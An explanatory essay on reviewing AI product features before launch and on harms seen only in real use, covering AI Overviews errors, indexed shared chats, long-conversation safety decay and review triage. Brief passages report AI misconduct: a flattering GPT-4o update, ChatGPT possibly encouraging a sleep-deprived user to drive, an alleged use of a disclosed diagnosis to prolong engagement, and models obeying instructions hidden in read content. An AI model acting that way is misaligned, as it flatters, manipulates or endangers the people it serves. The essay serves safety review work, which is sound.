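# Reviewing the risks of AI product features before launch, and the harms that appear only in real use

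## What a risk review before launch is

A pre-launch risk review is a structured examination of a product feature before its release. Reviewers ask whom the feature could harm, how, how often, and what would prevent it. Engineers have studied dangerous machines in a comparable way since about 1950, when the risks of space flight and some military systems gave rise to safety engineering (McDermid, Jia and Habli, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, 2025). Software companies now do something similar for features that use artificial intelligence (AI). According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 products and features that use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) between July 2025 and June 2026.

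An AI feature is a part of a product that people use, such as a button that summarises an email thread or an assistant that answers questions on a bank's website. It is built on a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, pictures or predictions. The feature also includes the interface, the written instructions its makers give the model, the default settings, the data it can read and the tools it can use. Changing any of these can change what goes wrong and who is affected.

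Reviewers borrow some terms from safety engineering. A hazard is a way a feature could lead to harm, and the risk of a hazard combines its probability with its severity. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) urged AI developers to use "risk" in this sense. The people at risk include bystanders, who never use the feature but are affected by it, such as someone who receives an email that another person's assistant got wrong.

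### One model in two products

Suppose a company uses a language model to summarise the tickets employees send to its helpdesk. If a summary drops a detail, a technician calls the employee and asks. Now suppose a hospital uses the same model to summarise colonoscopy reports, and doctors rely on the summaries to decide when patients should return. If a summary gives the wrong number of polyps, a patient may come back years too late. The hospital can tolerate far fewer errors than the helpdesk, even though the model is the same and its error rate may be too.

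The hospital case is close to a real one. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) by AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes tests of 17 AI products in or near everyday use. One of them, at Changi General Hospital, summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up examinations. The foundation gives the polyp count as an example of a single fact that can invalidate a summary, even though it may count no more than any other fact in a general score for summary quality.

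Safeguards also differ between products. Microsoft offers its image generator MAI-Image-2 to developers through a platform called Foundry and to the public through Bing Image Creator. For Foundry, the company added filters on requests and finished pictures, with stricter ones for imagery of children, and published documentation for developers. For Bing Image Creator, it also wrote guidance for users and gave them a way to report harmful pictures.

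### What a demonstration leaves open

In a demonstration, a feature's makers choose the inputs and the people who present it. A good demonstration proves that the feature can work, which is useful because many ideas fail at that point. It provides very little evidence of how often the feature will fail in production, when people use the live service for their own purposes. A feature that fails once in a hundred uses has about a 90% chance of getting through ten demonstrations without a fault. At a million uses a day, the same feature would fail about ten thousand times.

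Researchers who test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over several steps, use two scores to measure how reliably an agent succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the scores are 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k*. With *p* at 0.8 and five attempts, pass@k is 99.97% and pass^k is 33%. A presenter who can try a demonstration five times will therefore almost certainly get it to work, but a customer who uses the product once each weekday has only a 33% chance of a week without a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that 24 months of model development, up to early 2026, brought only small gains in overall reliability. Larger models were often less consistent from one run to the next, even where they had improved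 in other respects. In an interview quoted by Zabihi (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes the work between demonstration and product as a "march of nines", from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, in which each added nine is a large job in itself.

A demonstration also does not show which users the feature fails, because the presenter at a launch event is rarely a highly vulnerable user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put questions about health and money to three leading models and had another model score the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. It scored each answer once without information about the user and once with a profile written by a professional in the field. For highly vulnerable users, such as someone in debt, ill and isolated, the average score fell from about 5 ("safe") without the profile to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. Adding up to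 five personal facts to the question did not close the gap. The exact scores deserve little weight because the researchers did not check the grading model against human experts on any scale. But the drop for highly vulnerable users appeared with all three models and in both subjects.

It is even harder to tell from a stage demonstration what the consequences of a failure would be and who would bear them. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that organisations buying AI have little evidence on whether a system will create value or merely move work to another part of the process. For example, a summary feature creates new work for someone if every summary needs checking.

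### From idea to launch

A feature usually starts as a proposal, then goes through design, prototyping, testing and a limited release before it is released to everyone. Reviewers can intervene at four points in this process, and at each later point fewer changes are easy to make.

At the idea stage, a feature is only a description, so its purpose, its intended users and whether to build it at all are still open. Dropping the proposal takes only a meeting. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that removing a hazard from a design is better than controlling it afterwards, and one of their examples shows how early the chance to remove it can pass. Developers of a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States used each patient's past healthcare costs as the measure of medical need. Black patients spend less on healthcare than white patients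 with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this. The model could have scored perfectly on a later test of how well it predicted costs, because the mistake was in the choice of what to predict.

At the design stage, reviewers can still decide what data the feature reads, what it may do without asking, and what it does by default. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings inside the company's office software, must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instruction allowed it. The team behind Copilot Health, which answers personal health questions, worried that users leave out important details. Someone with a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight, although the two together can point to a blood clot, so the team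 designed the product to ask follow-up questions. Adding such a step after launch means rebuilding conversations that users are already used to.

Before a limited release, reviewers have a working feature to test. They can look at offline evaluations, which run the feature on a fixed set of inputs without live users, and at the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make it fail or cause harm. Filters, thresholds and the instructions to the model are still easy to change. In tests of MAI-Image-1, the predecessor of MAI-Image-2, Microsoft found that the model might draw children where the request only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. Retraining the model or rethinking the product's purpose would have taken far more work by then.

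Before full release, reviewers get their first evidence from people using the feature for their own purposes. They can still choose which countries and age groups get it, how quickly it rolls out, and whether it is on by default. Copilot Cowork was in an early-access programme from late March to June 2026, where the company looked for problems in real use and checked that the safeguards worked. Once everyone has the feature, returning users to the earlier version (a rollback) can stop further harm but cannot undo harm already done.

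McDermid and colleagues explain that in fields such as aerospace, engineers treat these points as stages of one piece of work. They begin a safety case early and revise it as the design develops. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Someone independent checks it before a regulator gives approval. Historically, most of the scrutiny has gone into the decision to deploy, with less for later updates. That suits AI features poorly, because a company may replace the underlying model or rewrite its instructions within weeks of launch, and the earlier review then no longer describes the product.

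### How it differs from other tests

A risk review draws on all the other kinds of test that companies run before launch. One kind, a capability evaluation, measures what a model can do, or tends to do, apart from any product. It might test whether the model can solve hard programming problems or help someone make a weapon. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety, and they call the study of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. They give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it moves among frail people who may step in its way, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

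*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarises a widely used framework, proposed by Weidinger and colleagues in 2023, that makes the same division in three layers. Capability tests examine the technical parts in isolation, tests of human interaction examine what happens when people use the system, and studies of systemic impact examine effects on institutions and society. A capability test can give early warning of harm but is not sufficient evidence of it. Feature review belongs mostly to the layer of human interaction. The Singapore pilot supports this. AI Verify Foundation found that its testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, because no standard set of questions matched what a particular hospital or airport needed to know. The exception was checking public-facing products for unsafe content.

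Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing hostile outsiders from harming the system. A feature can therefore pass every security test and still give a patient bad advice. In computer security, red-teaming means staging an attack to test an organisation's ability to detect and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing. In either sense, red-teaming can prove that a failure is possible, but it does not show how often ordinary users will meet that failure or prove that other failures are absent.

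Quality testing checks whether a feature meets its specification. A risk review must also check whether the feature hurts anyone when it works as specified. Car engineers have a standard for this, called "safety of the intended functionality", because earlier practice focused on breakdowns and assumed that a system working as intended was safe.

### Harm in its social and technical setting

These distinctions rest on what researchers call a sociotechnical argument, that harm comes from the way software, people and organisations act on one another, so nobody can assess it by inspecting the software alone. Kroll and colleagues support it with accidents in which no component failed. They also cite Boeing, which added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and told regulators that the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker aircraft was enough evidence. The airliner's version had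 key differences that pilots did not know about. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. A company that moves a proven model into a new product makes the same kind of inference.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument more sharply in 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the danger is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Defences therefore belong mostly outside the model, for instance in the scanners that check incoming mail.

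They limit their claim mainly to misuse and allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards do belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest and concerns where to put a safeguard. A safeguard inside the model, such as removing violent pictures from its training data, applies to every product that uses the model. But whether a given product is safe enough is still a question about that product, and on this point the sociotechnical side has the stronger argument.

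An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University recommends starting with the harms people could suffer in a particular use, then working back to the hazards that would produce them. Reviewing every use this way could take a lot of work, since one model may go into hundreds of products. In the Singapore pilot, many of the pairs of companies and outside testers spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. Most used only a few hundred test cases, and 13 of the 17 had trouble finding suitable test data. That much work is reasonable for a hospital tool but hard to justify for every small change to a menu, so companies have to choose what to review in depth.

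### Stating the conditions of use

If the verdict depends on the setting, reviewers need a written description of that setting. Makers of automated vehicles use one called the operational design domain, which describes the conditions, such as road type and weather, under which a vehicle should drive itself properly. A car that is safe on a highway on a clear day may not be safe in city traffic or in a storm. Khlaaf proposed extending the idea to AI in general, with a separate assessment for each intended use, because nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Aviation regulators similarly certify particular aircraft designs rather than "generic" vehicles. The proposed description covers the field of application, the people involved (including the exact job of any human who checks the outputs), the ways harm could occur, characteristics such as age, disability and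 language, and the assets that need protection.

For the helpdesk summariser, such a statement might limit the feature to English tickets of up to two pages, for technicians who can open the original with one click, and rule out use in disciplinary cases. Testers then know which conditions to reproduce and where the limits are. The company also knows when a change goes beyond those limits and needs a new review, such as offering the feature in Portuguese or to customers.

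The analogy with cars weakens because a vehicle can detect that it has left the highway and hand control back to the driver, whereas a text box accepts whatever people type. According to the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, users hold very long conversations with chatbots, which wear down the models' safety training, and car makers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even where a contract forbids it. Some companies plan for such use. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft lists "unsupported uses", which it can reasonably foresee but did not design or evaluate the system for. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2024) likewise counts the bad outcomes of any use, intended or not. A useful statement of conditions therefore also specifies whether the feature refuses, warns the user or passes the matter to a person when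 someone uses it outside those conditions.

### What a review can decide

A review has four possible outcomes. The company may launch the feature as it stands, or with changes, such as the approval step in Copilot Cowork. It may launch to fewer people, as Microsoft did in May 2026 when it opened Copilot Health to selected users in the United States aged 18 and over, the group it had done its research with before release. Or it may launch the feature as a preview, as Microsoft did with Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on websites, after its testers had tried realistic attacks and the team had added safeguards.

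The remaining outcome is a decision not to build. This can apply to part of a feature. Copilot Cowork, for example, refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance, which an agent with access to office email could easily attempt. Examples of whole features being rejected are harder to find. The products in Microsoft's case studies were all released, so they don't show how often its reviewers turn something down, and a proposal dropped at the idea stage, when the least work is lost, seldom leaves a public record.

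## Harms that a demonstration does not show

A feature that passes review can still cause kinds of harm that nobody saw in its demonstrations. A demonstration is short, and the presenter understands the product and wants it to work. After release, far more people use the feature, for months and alongside other features, and a few of them want it to fail. Documented harms fall into eight groups according to what hid them, though some cases belong in more than one. Each group has a question that reviewers could have asked before launch.

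### Rare failures and unexpected inputs

Large tests can miss rare failures, as demonstrations do. A test of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a million uses. When many people use a feature, they also ask questions that no tester would think of asking.

In May 2024, Google released AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. People soon began sharing odd and false answers on social media. Google explained in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that it had tested the feature before launch with red-teaming, samples of typical queries and trials on a proportion of live search traffic. But almost nobody had ever searched for "How many rocks should I eat?", so a sample of typical queries was unlikely to include it. Hardly any serious web pages dealt with the question either, a gap known as a "data void".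 A geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the summary linked to it. Other summaries drew on jokes in discussion forums, such as a suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

Google added that it had found content violating its policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. But this figure covers harmful or obscene content rather than wrong answers in general, and it does not account for how many people asked each query.

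Later findings about health answers are more troubling because the questions were ordinary. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that one of Google's AI summaries advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and said it could increase patients' risk of dying (Health Tech World, *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals*, 2026). EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* reports that another summary wrongly listed a Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, and that answers about the normal range for liver blood tests ignored differences in age, sex and ethnicity. Google removed some of the summaries (Patient Safety Learning, 2026) but maintained that most AI Overviews are accurate and link to reputable sources (AiNews).

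Google may well be right about most of them. The investigation found individual cases, which can't establish an error rate, and a feature can be accurate on average while failing on the questions where errors do the most damage. In 2024 Google had described the overall accuracy of AI Overviews as on par with featured snippets, an older search feature. Reviewers could have asked which questions could lead to serious injury if answered wrongly, and demanded a separate accuracy score for those. In an early sign of trouble, around the time of the 2024 launch, the Associated Press asked Google which wild mushrooms to eat and got a long answer that was mostly correct but left out a lot of information, according to Newsday.

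### Harm that builds up over time

Some harms develop only after hundreds of messages or weeks of use. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A tester who sends a single message about suicide would see only the correct reply.

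OpenAI then built tests for long conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports a further 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rate for that improvement, so nobody outside the company can work out how often ChatGPT still fails.

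Other harms develop between conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a controlled trial run with the MIT Media Lab. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT, and researchers assigned them at random to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and to socialise less. The trial is good evidence that heavy users are a group to watch. It only weakly supports the claim that heavy use made them lonely, because the researchers did not control how much each person used ChatGPT, and loneliness may have led to heavy use instead.

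Reviewers can learn little from averages about teenagers who use a chatbot for hours at a time. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that less than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Any harm from long sessions would be concentrated in that small group. OpenAI also said that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the conversation within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. Without a comparison group that got no reminder, this is weak evidence that the reminders work, since many would have stopped anyway.

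Before launch, reviewers could have asked how the feature behaves at the two-hundredth message and in the third month of use, and how it affects its heaviest users.

### Controls that users misread

The designers of a control and the presenter who demonstrates it know exactly what it does, but users have only the label, which many don't read. In 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users who created a link to a conversation choose whether search engines could find it. The dialog had an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", and below it the line "Allows it to be shown in web searches". Google indexed more than 4,500 shared conversations, some highly personal, according to Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*.

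At the end of July 2025, OpenAI removed the option that let search engines list shared ChatGPT chats. Its head of information security stressed that users had needed to opt in, first by choosing a chat to share and then by ticking a box, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore*. Many commentators could not see how anyone had misunderstood, but the programmer Simon Willison disagreed. His *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* (2025) lists what a user would need to know to make an informed choice, including that a link can be public yet impossible to guess, and that a website can decide whether search engines list its pages. He also points out that very few people want a private chat to appear on Google, so a user could reasonably assume the box meant something else.

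This is the better explanation, because similar incidents happened under quite different designs. xAI's chatbot Grok had a share button with no warning, and search engines indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, including at least one that contained a password. Meta's AI app had a button that posted a conversation to a public feed, and people published humiliating conversations with it. Willison thought the button's wording was clear, though he allowed that Meta might have changed it recently. Better labels help, but some people will always press a button without reading its label.

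Reviewers could have asked a dozen people outside the company to share a chat and then explain who could read it. They could also have asked what would happen to someone who ticked the box by accident, and whether the company could undo the mistake. It could not, because more than 100,000 shared chats had already reached the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages, according to researchers cited in Growtika's *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed Then Removed From Search but Still Remain Online*.

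Safety controls can mislead people too. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026, offers alerts to parents who link their account to their child's. Testers for Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to activate after linking and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts because of a crisis that evening could spend the most dangerous hours wrongly believing that an alert would come.

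### People who never use the feature

Companies learn about problems from users' complaints, ratings and changes in behaviour. These sources don't cover bystanders, and a user who harms them may be entirely satisfied. In March 2026, two boys at a private school in the United States received probation for using AI to make 350 fake nude pictures of their classmates, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune. For the software, each picture was a completed request. By then, Grok's image editing was the best-known case of this kind of harm.

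Bystanders may also include the people a system judges. A US federal court has allowed a discrimination suit to proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software. An older applicant with a disability alleges that the software screened him out partly by using signals such as medical leave, according to Gradient Flow's *What Workday, OpenAI, and a German court have in common*. The court has not ruled on his claim. But an employer testing such a product would normally try it as a recruiter, and would see the shortlist but not the applicants left off it.

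A conversation that seems to concern only the user can also endanger others. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The company admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might take this as play and subtly encourage it, which would put other road users at risk as well as the user.

A reviewer can look for such harms by asking who appears in the output, who receives it and who is judged by it, and then how each of them could find out about it and object. A report button inside the app would have been of little use to the classmates in the pictures, who may never have had an account.

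### Features that are safe apart

When a company reviews its features one at a time, each can pass while the combination is dangerous. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, and it can also respond to people in distress. One test might check whether it recalls facts correctly, and another whether it replies safely to a distressed message. Neither covers a distressed person whose earlier disclosures shape the reply. A man in California is suing OpenAI over this kind of case, alleging that ChatGPT used the bipolar diagnosis he had disclosed to keep him talking instead of directing him to help. According to Gradient Flow, his claim rests entirely on the memory feature. It is so far only an allegation.

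Forgetting earlier chats can also be dangerous. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts in one chat and asks a seemingly harmless question in another, the second chat looks ordinary on its own. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) noted that ChatGPT's ability to refer to past conversations made consistent safeguards harder to maintain. In May 2026, OpenAI responded with "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT consults them only when there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

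The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could lead ChatGPT to treat someone who is not suicidal as if they were, or to overlook someone who is. OpenAI limits how long it keeps the summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without them. But the safeguard is also a new feature that stores sensitive information, so it needs its own review.

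Checking every combination of features is rarely practical. A product with 20 features has 190 possible pairs, before counting larger groups. Reviewers can narrow the list by asking which existing features will be able to read what the new one stores or act on what it produces. They should test two features together when one stores personal information and the other influences a vulnerable person.

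### Hostile users and hostile content

Some users deliberately try to make a product misbehave, which a presenter doesn't do in a demonstration. After launching AI Overviews, Google saw nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. People also faked screenshots of dangerous answers about depression and smoking during pregnancy, which Google said had never appeared. Safety teams have to spend time separating such fakes from real failures.

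More determined users can spread a harmful request over several messages or chats so that no single part looks alarming. In OpenAI's tests of conversations involving possible harm to others, its May 2026 changes improved safe responses by 16% within long conversations and by 52% across separate ones. These gains show that there was considerable room for improvement, but how much remains is unclear because OpenAI withheld the starting rates here too.

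Hostile content can reach a feature without its user doing anything wrong. A summariser or agent reads web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and a model may treat instructions hidden in them as if they came from its user. Jokes and marketing can also cause trouble. The forum users who recommended glue for pizza were not attacking Google. Nolan reports that some marketing professionals discussed filling Grok's public conversations with mentions of their products to influence search rankings. It is unclear whether that would have worked.

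Reviewers can ask who would gain from making the feature fail, and where that person could put text that the feature will read. The second question is often easier to answer, because engineers know which sources the feature reads even when they cannot guess who might tamper with them.

### Errors shared by a whole population

Some harms are hard to detect in any single conversation because they come from many people receiving similar answers. Suppose each doctor in a town answers a question wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others. A patient who consults two doctors will get two wrong answers only once in 10,000 cases. If both doctors rely on the same summary, and it is wrong 1% of the time, the patient will get two wrong answers once in 100 cases, so the second opinion adds no protection.

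CNBC (2025) reported that AI Overviews had about two billion monthly users in more than 200 countries by mid-2025. According to Search Engine Journal, the search marketing company Ahrefs examined 146 million pages of search results and found that 44.1% of medical queries produced an AI Overview, more than double the overall rate. The feature therefore appears especially often where errors matter most. Health organisations complained that identical searches produced different summaries at different times, which means that a given mistake does not reach everyone who runs the same search, but is harder for outsiders to find and report.

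Changes in social behaviour are harder still to observe. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey by the psychologist Mitch Prinstein of more than 2,000 middle school pupils in one US state. More than half already used chatbots, and roughly two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. The survey does not establish that chatbots caused this preference, because these children may have found friendships difficult before they used chatbots. If chatbots did cause it, a reviewer reading the transcripts might find nothing wrong with any individual conversation.

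Before launch, it helps to ask what would change if everyone in a town, a school or a profession used the feature, and who would have the data to notice. For a feature that gives medical advice, that might be a poison centre or a cancer charity. The company's own records usually end when the user closes the page, before anyone has acted on the advice.

### Use that drifts from its purpose

A review covers the conditions of use that the company wrote down, but people who come to trust a product try it for other things. OpenAI's *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried roughly twice as many distinct tasks. A company sees this as a commercial success, but it also means that a typical customer may soon be using the product in ways the reviewers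 never considered.

The most serious shift in how people use general assistants has been towards emotional support. OpenAI said in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal decisions as well as for search, coding and writing. One of them was Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about her death. In January 2026, a workshop of more than 30 specialists organised for the World Health Organization recommended that governments and industry treat generative AI as a public mental health concern, including products that were not designed for mental health.

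Reviewers can ask what else a person who likes the feature will try with it, and which of those uses would be dangerous. They can also decide what evidence of a new use should lead to another review, such as users starting to ask a writing assistant about medication.

### How many people are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to hundreds of thousands of people or more, as The Decoder calculated.

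| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users (October 2025) | People, if the share held at 900 million (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The last column is a projection. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but neither it nor the company's announcement in May gave a new estimate of the shares. By September 2026 OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users, which would mean about 700,000 and 1.5 million people at the same rates, but that total covers all of its products, including its programming tool Codex, as CTV News explained.

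The rows should not be added together, because one person can show several signs. The estimates also depend on how OpenAI detects those signs. The company accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The figures also don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been in crisis without it, and some may have received useful help. A review can use the figures to estimate how many people a poor response could reach. If ChatGPT had mishandled the conversations of 1% of the people with signs of suicidal intent, 12,000 people a week would have been affected.

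### What could have been foreseen

After an accident, almost any harm looks predictable. A fairer standard is whether there was a warning before launch, such as an earlier case or a test result, or whether a test of reasonable size would have found the problem.

By this standard, the indexing of shared chats was foreseeable. Google had removed conversations with its chatbot, Bard, from search results in 2023, and the press had reported on Meta's public feed in June 2025, several weeks before OpenAI withdrew its option. The Grok case is the hardest to excuse. xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, used OpenAI's embarrassment to promote Grok, whose own share links were open to search engines. Journalists found the 370,000 indexed conversations within weeks.

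Testers also showed early signs of emotional reliance. In 2024, before OpenAI released a more human-sounding voice for ChatGPT, outside testers thanked the chatbot more often than before, and some said "I'll miss you" when testing ended, according to a press account on the MIT Media Lab's website. This led OpenAI to study users' emotional well-being. But it did not announce until October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for new models. By then it had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model for being too flattering, and had acknowledged in a post about its aims for ChatGPT that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

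In the new tests, which included more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025 gave the desired response in 50% of those conversations, and its replacement did so in 97%. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the scores were 27% and 92%. OpenAI had selected hard cases, so the August version did not fail this often in everyday use. But the company wrote the tests and improved the model within a few months, which suggests it could have done at least some of this work before the August release.

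Harms that arise in long conversations are also foreseeable. Testing long conversations is slower and more expensive than testing single messages, but users were already having them, and OpenAI could draw on real-world scenarios to build its test. Harm to bystanders is foreseeable whenever a feature can alter a photograph of a real person or rank people for a job.

The case of the rocks is more difficult because nobody could reasonably have been expected to list that particular question. The screenshots then led more people to search for it. But Google could have foreseen the general problem of a strange question whose only answer online is a joke. After the launch, it built a way to detect nonsensical queries and restricted the use of satire. A team that had listed types of bad source material, rather than individual questions, might have made these changes earlier.

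The effects on whole populations were the hardest to predict, particularly how years of conversation with chatbots might alter children's friendships. Reviewers could have guessed there would be some effect, but not its size or even whether it would be mostly good or bad, and no test lasting a few weeks could have settled it. The same applies to how a feature would interact with others that did not exist at the time. For these harms, the company needs to decide before launch what it will measure afterwards and who will be responsible for checking the results.

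## Choosing which features get a full review, and who reviews them

A large company makes far more product changes than it can study. Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year (Protti, 2026, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*). If each review took 50 hours, the low end of what many teams spent in the Singapore pilot, 20,000 reviews would take a million hours, or a year's work for more than 500 people. Companies therefore use triage, a quick first sorting that sends some features to full review and lets the rest through with standard checks.

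Triage can send a harmless feature to full review, which wastes some weeks of work, or let through a dangerous one, and then nobody may look at it closely again until people complain. Let *p* be the chance that a feature has a serious flaw, *r* the chance that a full review would find and fix it, *H* the cost of the harm and *C* the cost of the review. The review is worth doing when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. In an invented example where the review costs $10,000, the harm would cost $5 million and *r* is one half, the review is worth doing once *p* passes 0.4%, or one feature in 250. Some harms can't be given an honest price, but the calculation shows that a review can be worth doing even when a feature is probably fine.

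### Rules that send a feature to review

The simplest rule is to give a full review to everything in a category. In 2024, Microsoft's central reviewers looked at every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of its own Phi models, according to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). This rule needs no interpretation, but it works only for categories that are small and easy to recognise.

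For everything else, companies rely on a questionnaire. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. In the year to June 2026, the company rewrote the rules that set the risk level and added quality control to check that the resulting assessments suit the product. Employees don't need to be experts in risk to fill in the form, but they do need to understand the questions and answer them candidly.

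Microsoft has a stricter process for what it calls Sensitive Uses. According to its submission to the OECD, teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about such uses and take extra steps. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritises access to healthcare. It also qualifies if its use or misuse could cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's example of a restriction on human rights is a camera system in a public place that could limit people's right to assemble.

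Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. More than 450 of them, almost a quarter, came between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases involved agents or other autonomous functions in office software, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Of the custom systems, nearly 21% were for healthcare and life sciences and 10% for financial services. Microsoft handled five or six generative AI reviews for every Sensitive Use case, though one product can go through both.

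The three Sensitive Use criteria describe consequences, so someone has to foresee what a feature could cause before they can apply them. Copilot Cowork went to a Sensitive Use review because it is an agent, yet none of the criteria mentions agents. A less experienced engineer might have seen it as just an email assistant and not sent it for review. In 2025, Microsoft also set up an Emerging Technologies programme to examine new capabilities, such as memory and control of a computer, that its formal policies may not cover yet.

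A questionnaire is easier to answer correctly if it asks for facts about the feature itself. Almost any such questionnaire should include seven facts, and the wording of the questions matters as much as their subject.

| Trigger | Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | Is the feature designed for children? | Can anyone under 18 use it or appear in its output? |
| Health | Is this a medical product? | Can a user ask about symptoms, medication or suicide and get an answer? |
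| Images of real people | Does it create pictures of real people? | Can a user upload or name a real person and get a picture back? |
| Actions without confirmation | Is it fully autonomous? | Can it send, buy, delete or publish anything before the user approves that step? |
| New data | Does it collect new personal data? | Does it read, combine or keep anything that the product did not use before? |
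| New audience | Is this a new product? | Will any country, language, age group or type of customer get it for the first time? |
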